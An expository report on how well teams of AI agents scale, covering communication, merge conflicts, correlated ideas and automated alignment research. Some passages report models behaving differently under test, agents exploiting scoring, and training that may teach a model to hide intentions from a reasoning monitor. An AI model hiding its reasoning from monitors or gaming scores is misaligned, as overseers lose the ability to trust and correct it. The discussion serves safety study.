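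When the parts of a task are nearly independent, communication between agents does little harm but may not help much either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned. In the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token.

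Alignment research contains both kinds of work. Ten agents can test ten training methods for sycophancy with little communication. Working out why a model began to deceive its users is more like the planning game, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one. A laboratory that measured a team's benefit on the first task would probably overestimate its benefit on the second.

### How large a team can grow

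Testing widely spaced team sizes is the best way to look for a maximum, but the result depends on what the researchers measure. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight web development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. They defined the optimum as the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent. It was close to eight agents for seven tasks and six for the other.

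Tokens per agent is a poor measure of productivity. Suppose one agent builds an application using 100,000 tokens. Seven more agents join, and each uses 10,000 tokens to read the instructions but contributes nothing. The team has used 170,000 tokens, or 21,250 per agent. By this measure, efficiency has improved almost fivefold, although the application took 70% more tokens and was finished no sooner. Wu and colleagues themselves note that the measure does not directly capture quality or elapsed time.

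The rising part of their curve is more informative. Beyond about eight agents, each agent used more tokens on average, so the total grew faster than the team. We would expect this if each added agent also gave the others more to read. But this pattern does not show that a team of eight finishes first or builds the best application.

They also designed a team with specialised roles and a coordinator, based on Brooks's surgical team. It achieved competitive quality with a similar number of tokens, but took longer than other arrangements. One plausible reason is that agents had to wait while the coordinator passed work between them, which can slow a team even when its structure reduces communication.

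Anthropic tested much larger teams for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic varied the team size from 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with diminishing returns. A maximum near eight or ten agents is therefore not a general limit. But because the time was fixed, the test measured how much the result improved with team size, not how much sooner a larger team could reach a given result. Diminishing returns can also have causes other than communication, since the last points on a benchmark are often the hardest to gain.

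In one of Anthropic's tests, 100 agents with only messaging tools organised themselves into a hierarchy, in which about a dozen became sub-leads between the lead and the rest. Their task was to write mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The same model kept a flat structure when the task was to build a knowledge base. So agents can form a hierarchy without special training, at least when the work seems to call for one.

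OpenAI went further, using a group of about 10,000 agents working at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues report that agents could message others in their own group, while human researchers chose the problems and carried insights between groups. This shows that a very large team can produce an important result, but we can't tell how much the size helped, because OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent.

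Better organisation can also help without better models. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave an old and a redesigned team of agents the same models and the same amount of time to build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program. The redesigned team did better with every choice of models. With one model, it passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the company had to stop the old team before its second hour. Cursor was testing its own product, but the result supports the view that the limits measured today depend partly on the team's design. Anthropic's game-building test also suggests that these limits can change. Older models merged a smaller share of their code as teams grew, but newer models handled large teams better.

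### Facts that only one agent holds

Dividing work among agents takes time and money, and it can also split up evidence that a single agent would have in one place. An agent in a team may have a decisive fact and fail to mention it, or mention it and fail to convince the others.

Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a type of experiment that psychologists have long used with people. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four agents know the same two points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent sees two points for Ann and one for Ben, so Ann looks better. But together they know four points for Ben and only two for Ann. The group can discover this only if each member shares the point only it knows and takes the others' points seriously.

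The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each model and counted how often a majority chose the better option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could judge the evidence, but most groups failed to combine it.

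These percentages do not apply to teamwork in general, because the experimenters arranged the facts to make the shared evidence misleading. In most research, shared evidence is more reliable. Mythos 5's large lead also suggests that stronger models may largely overcome the problem.

Still, some cases in alignment research look similar. Nine agents may report that a training method has made a model honest, while a tenth has noticed that the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. If the tenth agent leaves this out of its report, or the others treat it as an oddity, the team will recommend a method that does not work.

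A reporting tree could make such losses more likely. It saves time because leads pass on summaries instead of everything they read, but a lead that doesn't recognise an odd result as important may leave it out. Letting every agent read every other agent's full record would avoid this, but would bring back the communication overhead of a fully connected team. A less time-consuming compromise is to have agents list unexpected results separately from their conclusions, and have one agent read all the lists before the team decides.

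## Merging work that depends on other work

Agents that communicate efficiently still have to make their work fit together. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this comes from programming, because each change someone merges into the shared code leaves a record that researchers can count.

### How two changes conflict

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version of a project. Suppose agents A and B each copy version 1. A rewrites lines 40 to 60 of a file to make the program save data faster, while B changes lines 50 to 70 to add backups. Each agent tests its own copy, and both copies work. Each then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that must be accepted before it is merged.

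A's request is merged first, and the shared code becomes version 2. B's change edits lines that A has replaced, so Git marks a merge conflict, and someone must decide what the combined lines should be. B can redo its change on top of version 2, but other agents may meanwhile merge changes that conflict with it again. If B abandons the request instead, its work is lost.

Each change is more likely to conflict with another as the team grows. Suppose every agent submits one change to version 1, any two changes have a 2% chance of conflicting, and the agents repair each conflict before the next change goes in. The tenth change must fit with nine others, so its chance of merging cleanly is 0.98⁹, or 83%. The eightieth must fit with 79 others, so its chance is 20%. On average, 91% of changes merge cleanly at the first attempt in a team of 10, and 50% in a team of 80.

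Git compares only text, so it misses some incompatible changes. Suppose A makes a timer count in milliseconds instead of seconds, and B, in another file, adds a feature that sets the timer to 30, meaning 30 seconds. No lines overlap, so the merge succeeds, but the timer now runs out after 30 milliseconds. Only a test of the combined program would reveal the mistake.

### A game built by up to 80 agents

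Anthropic's search for security flaws largely avoided these problems, because an agent that misses a flaw does not damage anyone else's work. To study a task where agents depend more on each other's work, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each team had 12 hours to work, with a forum, a shared code repository and a virtual machine for each agent. The researchers tested five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

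They tracked the share of pull requests that each team merged, along with a measure they call code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, they took the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, weighting each file by the proportion the agent had written. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while one that wrote 10% of each of two files scores 0.9. Both measures are needed because a team can easily merge everything if its members never touch the same files.

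The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, about one per agent per hour, but merged very few. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively large amount of shared code, although sharing was fairly low for every model.

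Keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide a program if someone has planned how the files will fit together. It works less well when a change affects many files. We can't tell from the experiment which approach makes better software, because all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had incomprehensible interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which better merging would not fix.

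The researchers also varied the instructions. They told some teams only to organise themselves, gave some a list of specialist groups to form, and gave others a chief executive who assigned the work. The variations made little difference to the results, so telling agents to form a hierarchy does not by itself solve the integration problem.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A project with a much better product shows how quickly parallel work can stop being parallel. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

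The team had no lead agent and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the later one to choose another. After finishing, the agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

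This worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. The test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. Running 16 agents no longer helped, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

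Carlini divided the task using GCC, a compiler that already worked. A test program chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, leaving the rest to the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the cause. Because the agents were now testing different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

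Some pairs of files still failed together although each file worked on its own, and finding them required another method. Such faults are hard to find because there are so many possible pairs, 499,500 in a program with 1,000 files.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to catch this, but the problem persisted when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code. The kernel episode supports this view, because it was a person who noticed that the work could no longer be divided and who redesigned it.

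### Agreeing on lines but not on meaning

The compiler was a single project, without a comparison group. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested integration more systematically, with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each build one small feature, with an average of 52 changed lines. The two features are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing code that contains both. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when simply merged.

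Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes. If standard merging fails, a small model tries to clean up trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. The researchers then run the tests for both features on the merged code.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds a feature that can fail, but independent failures would have lowered the rate only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The steeper decline suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work.

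Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the others, and naming exact files and line numbers also helped. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines, and Khatua and colleagues call this spatial coordination. They were worse at semantic coordination, or agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

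The researchers also read 50 failed attempts closely. In 42% of them, one agent clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not been told. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents did not exchange the information they needed. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned its partner that adding a section would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and went ahead.

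Four months later, CooperBench (2026) published results with a newer model, GPT-5.5. Pairs of agents could now share code through Git. In another arrangement, one agent led, and the two shared a task list and a notes file.

| Arrangement | Success on both features | Median time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s | 1 |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s | 1.12 |
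| Two agents with a lead, task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s | 0.87 |

The single agent ran on a busier machine, so both speed-ups are slightly too high. The penalty for working in a pair shrank from about half of the success rate to five percentage points, which could be chance. We cannot credit the model alone for the smaller penalty, because the tools also changed.

The shared notes seem to have been important. In a smaller test, the team succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks with all its tools. It succeeded on 15 of 46 without the notes and 20 of 48 without the task list.

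The lead improved the result by producing one combined version, but this took time. The other agent typically finished after 2 minutes and 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about as long again merging the two features, repeating the tests and closing the task list. A single agent needed less than two minutes per feature, so integrating a feature took longer than writing one. If a lead took that long over every further feature, a team of any size would never overtake a single agent.

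Larger pieces of work should give better results, because they take longer to write and may not take much longer to merge. These features were tiny, and the researchers had chosen them to overlap. Several agents can also merge pairs in parallel, which combines 16 pieces in four rounds instead of 15 consecutive merges.

In 87% of the cases where the team with a lead failed, the combined code did not run at all, so no test could start. CooperBench concludes that the bottleneck is integrating the features rather than writing them. This is probably right for these tasks, though they were designed to make integration difficult.

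### Faster to a partial result

Teams of agents do save time on larger programs. In the ProgramBench test, agents receive a compiled program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares a single agent with a team of three on 166 such tasks. Each team member worked on its own copy, shared code through Git and could message the others. Anthropic scored the unfinished programs at intervals by the share of hidden tests they passed.

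The team reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as the single agent, but used more tokens. Anthropic repeated the comparison with two later models and larger teams.

| Model | Agents | Speed-up to a score of 0.6 | Speed-up per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 3 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 5 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 5 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The slight fall between the last two models may come from a change in how elapsed time was measured. Anthropic calculates elapsed time from the number of tokens each agent reads and writes, plus the time its tools take. The *System Card* for Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) counted only the busiest agent's time, which leaves out the time agents spend waiting for each other. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) included waiting. The 2.2 figure is therefore probably a little too high, and 2.0 is the more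 reliable estimate for five agents.

A score of 0.6 is also some way short of a finished program, and Fable 5.1 reaches 0.876 working alone. With Opus 4.8, the team's lead over the single agent shrank until their scores converged near the end of the run. This may be because agents can build separate parts quickly, while the remaining faults lie where the parts meet, or because the easy tests run out. In either case, a speed-up measured halfway through a project does not apply to the whole project.

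The gain from adding agents was larger for searching the web, which needs much less integration than programming. Anthropic reports that teams of five agents running Opus 5 found obscure facts 5.6 times as fast as a single agent, and teams of ten 5.9 times as fast. Part of this gain comes from unequal token limits, which is how five agents could be more than five times as fast. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens, while each team member could use only one million. We would still expect a larger gain from searching than from programming, because a fact that one agent finds does not have to fit into code that another has written.

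The web applications that Vals AI used also test integration, because each one needs a database, an interface and other parts that work together. A team cost roughly two to five times as much as a single agent, and only Sol's medium-effort team scored significantly higher, with a gain of 2.3 to 12.4 points (95% confidence interval).

Opus 5.5's lead, which used written agreements, took the most care over integration. At maximum effort, its team cost $122 per application, compared with about $24 for a single agent. The interval for the difference in score runs from −1.4 to 8.3 points, so fifty applications are too few to tell whether the extra care helped. One team spent about $189 and ran out of time while still checking its work.

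### Integration in alignment research

All these results come from software and web search tasks. Khatua and colleagues expect their findings to apply wherever agents have conflicting roles or resources and cannot see each other's work, but they tested only programming. Any conclusions about alignment research drawn from these results are therefore inferences.

Some alignment work needs hardly any integration. If ten agents each test a different way to reduce sycophancy and a lab wants only the best one, it can discard the rest. The lab has to integrate findings when it wants to use several at once, either in one training procedure or in one argument that a model is safe.

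The first example is the training procedure. Chen and colleagues' agents looked for methods to fix ten alignment failures, but a company would want one model with all ten fixed. One method might train the model to keep its answer when a user objects, and another might train it to admit mistakes. Each might work when researchers test it alone, but when they combine the two, the later training may undo the earlier, or the model may learn to resist valid corrections. In either case, the training code can run without an error, just as Git merged the two changes to the timer.

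Researchers can detect some of these problems by testing combinations. Ten methods can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. If each test takes 30 minutes on one processor, like the training runs in Chen and colleagues' study, 100 processors could finish all of them in about five hours. So when models are small and results can be scored, a laboratory can run much of the integration work in parallel. Testing every combination becomes impractical for a large model that takes weeks to train. The order of training may matter too, and ten methods can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

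The technique that rescued the compiler project would only partly help. A laboratory could start from an established training procedure and replace one component at a time, as the agents did with GCC's files, to find which component lowers a score. But GCC was known to work, and nobody has a model known to be aligned that could serve as the standard for the whole system.

Safety arguments are harder to test because they have no program to run. For example, one agent might show that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches most attempts at sabotage. Another might find that penalising suspicious reasoning during training makes the model behave better on tests. But the penalty may also teach the model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and then the monitor would no longer work. A report that included both findings would look stronger than either finding alone,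 even though the second undermines the first. This is a different problem from several agents making the same mistake, because both findings may be correct.

For code, Khatua and colleagues recommend agreements that agents can check and tests of the combined work before anyone declares it finished. Both would probably help here too. In alignment research, the team could record the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version, the stage of training and whether the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Whenever the team adds a finding, an agent could compare these conditions and repeat the earlier safety tests on the combined system. In the monitoring example, the conditions for the first finding would include "no training pressure on written reasoning", so the conflict would become visible as soon as another agent proposed the penalty. This method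 would still miss conditions that nobody thought to write down.

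## Duplicated ideas among copies of one model

Merging is difficult because agents build different pieces that have to fit together. Several copies of one model can also build the same piece, which is a separate problem. In an early version of its game-building test, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

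When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, each agent in a group had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could message one another.

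Copies behave alike because they run the same model, usually with the same tools and instructions. They differ only in what they have seen, which is almost nothing at the start of a project. It does little harm when two copies choose the same branch name, but repeating each other's experiments wastes time and money.

### The best of a thousand similar ideas

The success of a search for a good method depends on its best idea rather than its average one. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and a team can test all its ideas and keep the best. If the ideas are independent, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above. Adding researchers therefore brings steeply diminishing returns even if their ideas are independent, because going from 100 ideas to 1,000 adds only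 0.73 standard deviations.

Ideas from copies of one model are not independent, because the copies bring the same knowledge and the same blind spots to a problem. We can write the quality of agent i's idea, in standard deviations from the mean, as:

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

Z is the part all copies share on this problem, and Eᵢ is the part unique to agent i. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ is 0 if the copies' ideas have nothing in common and 1 if they are equally good or bad every time. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) splits equally correlated variables the same way.

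Z is the same for every copy, so the best idea is simply the one with the largest E. Since Z is zero on average, it drops out of the expected result:

expected best of n correlated ideas = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of n independent ideas

If ρ is 0.75, the factor is √0.25, or one half. The best idea from 1,000 copies then lies 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best from 12 independent researchers. The 1,000 copies match about 56 independent researchers if ρ is 0.5 and four if it is 0.9.

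The average does not show how uneven the results are. Suppose a project needs an idea at least two standard deviations above the mean. About one idea in 44 meets that threshold.

| Ideas | Average best, independent | Average best, ρ = 0.75 | Chance of success, independent | Chance of success, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 90% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | over 99% | 33% |

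When ideas are correlated, success depends mostly on Z. If Z is 1, the model's shared knowledge points in a good direction and about one idea in 86 is good enough, so 1,000 copies are almost certain to find one. If Z is 0, only about one idea in 32,000 is good enough, so 1,000 copies will almost certainly fail. A modest team is therefore enough for some problems, but even a huge team of copies is unlikely to solve others without new information or a different model.

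The value 0.75 is illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, but a few research ideas may be far better than that distribution allows, which would make extra attempts more valuable. It assumes that agents produce all their ideas at once, although they learn from each round of results, and that the team can tell which idea is best.

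### When nobody can pick out the best idea

On a fuzzy task, no score identifies the best idea, so a team may have to pool its members' judgments, for example by voting. Correlation does much more damage here. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth:

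N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the copies' judgments are as correlated as their ideas (ρ = 0.75), 1,000 copies are worth 1.33 independent judges. Adding more copies hardly changes this, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. The same 1,000 copies could therefore do the work of 12 independent researchers in a search with a reliable score, but barely more than the work of one when judging whether a safety argument is convincing.

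Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the variety of answers in teams of up to 30 small models. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that read one another's answers produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. On mathematics problems without answer choices, they produced the variety of 1.8 independent agents, compared with about 6 when each agent reconsidered only its own answer. Agents also agree when they all find the right answer, so low variety isn't always a fault.

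In their tests, only mixing different models exceeded the ceiling. Yang, Qu and colleagues likewise found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. Giving the agents different personas also helped, though by only 1 to 6 percentage points when they voted on two of the benchmarks. Both studies mainly tested small models on questions with known answers, so their figures may not apply to leading models doing research.

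### Different models with similar habits

Mixing models helps less if they all prefer the same kinds of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. For each paper, they found four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, then had each model propose a new idea based on those studies' titles and abstracts.

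Another model sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven categories for each. Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas.

The nine models came from five developers and all favored the same kind of idea, so a team that mixed them would still propose too many ideas of that kind. Part of this tendency may come from the instructions, which asked the models to look for gaps across the papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of different people, so we would expect them to vary more than one person's ideas. But a comparison with many people is the right one for a company that wants copies of one model to do the work of many researchers.

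The pattern also appears outside science. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas, including business ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects. Ideas from language models, some as old as GPT-3, were significantly more alike than people's ideas, both in the pooled data and in each dataset.

These studies measure how similar ideas are, while ρ describes how similar they are in quality. Two ideas of the same kind can differ greatly in how well they work. The studies give good reason to expect a correlation well above zero, but they don't measure its size.

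### Nine agents with nine starting points

Wen and colleagues had nine agents, all copies of one model, do alignment research. In their weak-to-strong task, the strong model had four billion parameters and the weak one half a billion, and both judged which of two chat responses was better. The agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers.

The researchers also compared two ways of starting a team of nine agents. In one team, each agent received its own vague direction, such as trying interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight, while agents in the other team received none. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions quickly settled on similar ideas, though according to Anthropic they still reached almost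 three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of 11 families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment, which is 0 bits when all nine agents use the same family and 3.17 bits when each uses a different one. Entropy did not collapse in the team with directions, but it collapsed quickly in the team without them, as the agents converged on self-training and a few other families.

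The directions worked better when they were vague. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out, and the agents made much less progress. The pool contained too many ideas of the same kind, especially self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. An agent with only a general direction could run a small test and change its plan.

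Spreading out was useful because several unrelated methods worked well and nobody knew in advance which ones would. One method kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped them, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap. Another trained first on the examples the weak model was most confident about and then on all of them, and it recovered 0.68. Agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

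Wen and colleagues also tried three ways for agents to share findings. Agents could search a database by keyword, query it through a search tool, or keep a full copy of everyone's findings in their own workspace. The full copy worked best, because agents came across useful results they would not have thought to look for. The researchers made this comparison in small trials during development and did not repeat it at full scale.

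The agents' methods transferred only partly to new problems. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on programming. The researchers also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 on the original task, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simplified version of one step was to blame, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The agents also exploited the scoring. Adding copies would not solve these problems, because every copy would still be trying to raise the same score on the same data.

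Most importantly for the question of scale, Wen and colleagues used nine agents in both teams, so their experiment shows that directions mattered but doesn't measure how much each extra agent contributed. We don't know whether 18 agents would have reached 0.97 in half the time, or whether three would have taken any longer than nine. The suggestion that thousands of agents could compress months of research into hours goes far beyond this evidence.

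Anthropic also suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for the models' lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth trying. This can work only if the experiments test different ideas. The team without directions had as many agents but made much less progress.

### Ten alignment failures

In the follow-up study, Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their teams of five agents made progress on all ten alignment failures, including prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

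| Alignment failure | Gap to a perfect score closed | Methods proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 |

For every failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier study provided, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

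Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year, covering seven of the ten failures. These people had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all the human ideas together averaged 20%. But compared with the best human idea, Anthropic says the agents' method was 20% better.

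The humans could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents did so for up to two days. The agents also produced 150 ideas, compared with six from the humans. If all the ideas were independent and the agents' were no better on average, the best of 150 would still lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.3 for the best of six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents can test many ideas cheaply, but weak evidence that their ideas are better.

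The agents mostly proposed one technique for each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that follows a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. The agents shared a model, and they also all read the same survey of earlier work.

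Some of this convergence was sensible. On sycophancy, the agents closed no more than 6% of the gap when the researchers allowed only ordinary training on example answers. Allowing self-distillation, the core of the popular technique, raised this to 18.7%. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it did better. A proposal that uses a familiar technique can still contain a useful improvement, so 98% agreement on the technique does not mean that nearly all the work was wasted.

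But the agents may still have missed better methods. In two further runs, the researchers accepted a proposal only if another model judged it surprising enough. The best score rose on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking. They then tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another rates the result. For power seeking, the surprising method produced a far safer model than the usual method did. For sycophancy, it did worse than the usual method and barely improved on the untrained model.

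**Different starting ideas.** Unlike Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that assigning different ideas to agents did not improve results. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. Some teams had no human idea, some had one idea shared by all five agents, and some had five different ideas. The single shared idea didn't help either. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for those with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3.

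This test used more runs than the earlier one, which compared a single team of each kind. However, it gave agents specific ideas instead of vague directions, and Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas work less well. One family of jailbreak methods may also be clearly better than the others, in which case trying a variety would help little. Assigned directions probably help most when several approaches could work and agents have a reason to stay with their assigned one for a while.

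**A weaker model improves a stronger one.** Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of fixing all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

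This is an impressive result for so few attempts. But both figures come from Petri audits of the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the full training has to cover many other failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

More attempts do not always help. In another run, 12 agents worked for seven days on the same kind of problem with an open model of 72 billion parameters. They found their best solution 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. The agents could have raised the safety score further by making the model refuse harmless requests, but the rules excluded such solutions. Chen and colleagues did not compare different team sizes either, so we cannot tell how much sooner 12 agents found that solution than six would have.

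### Many targets or one best answer

Duplication does less harm when a team wants many different results, as in Anthropic's search for security flaws. In the code that both groups searched, the 45 agents that shared a forum found flaws at about the same cost as the agents that worked separately, so sharing did not clearly make each agent more productive. But the team with the forum kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. The separate agents found only 12 of the team's 266 flaws, plus nine that the team had missed. Although all 45 agents started with the same instructions, they built their own tools and learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

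Adding copies should help more with alignment work that searches for flaws, such as finding situations in which a model misbehaves, than with the search for one training method that fixes the misbehaviour, as long as the agents can see what others have already found. Finding a flaw is useful even if another agent has found a more serious one, but the second-best training method may be of very little use.

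### Sharing results without losing variety

A shared forum shows agents what others have tried, which can prevent duplication, but it can also draw them all towards the leading approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The forum's benefit remains uncertain because each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

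The kind of information agents share also seems to matter. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams of agents 11 optimisation problems that a computer could score. Some teams used copies of one model, and others mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. After agents read one another's complete solutions, their attempts became more alike within a single round. In three common ways of organising these exchanges, sharing solutions slightly helped the teams of copies, which had little variety to lose, but hurt the mixed teams.

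Criticism worked when faults were easy to find. In one problem, agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic could suggest removing an item. Mixed teams that exchanged criticism produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for copies. In another problem, agents had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, and faults were much harder to spot. The mixed teams succeeded in none of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for copies.

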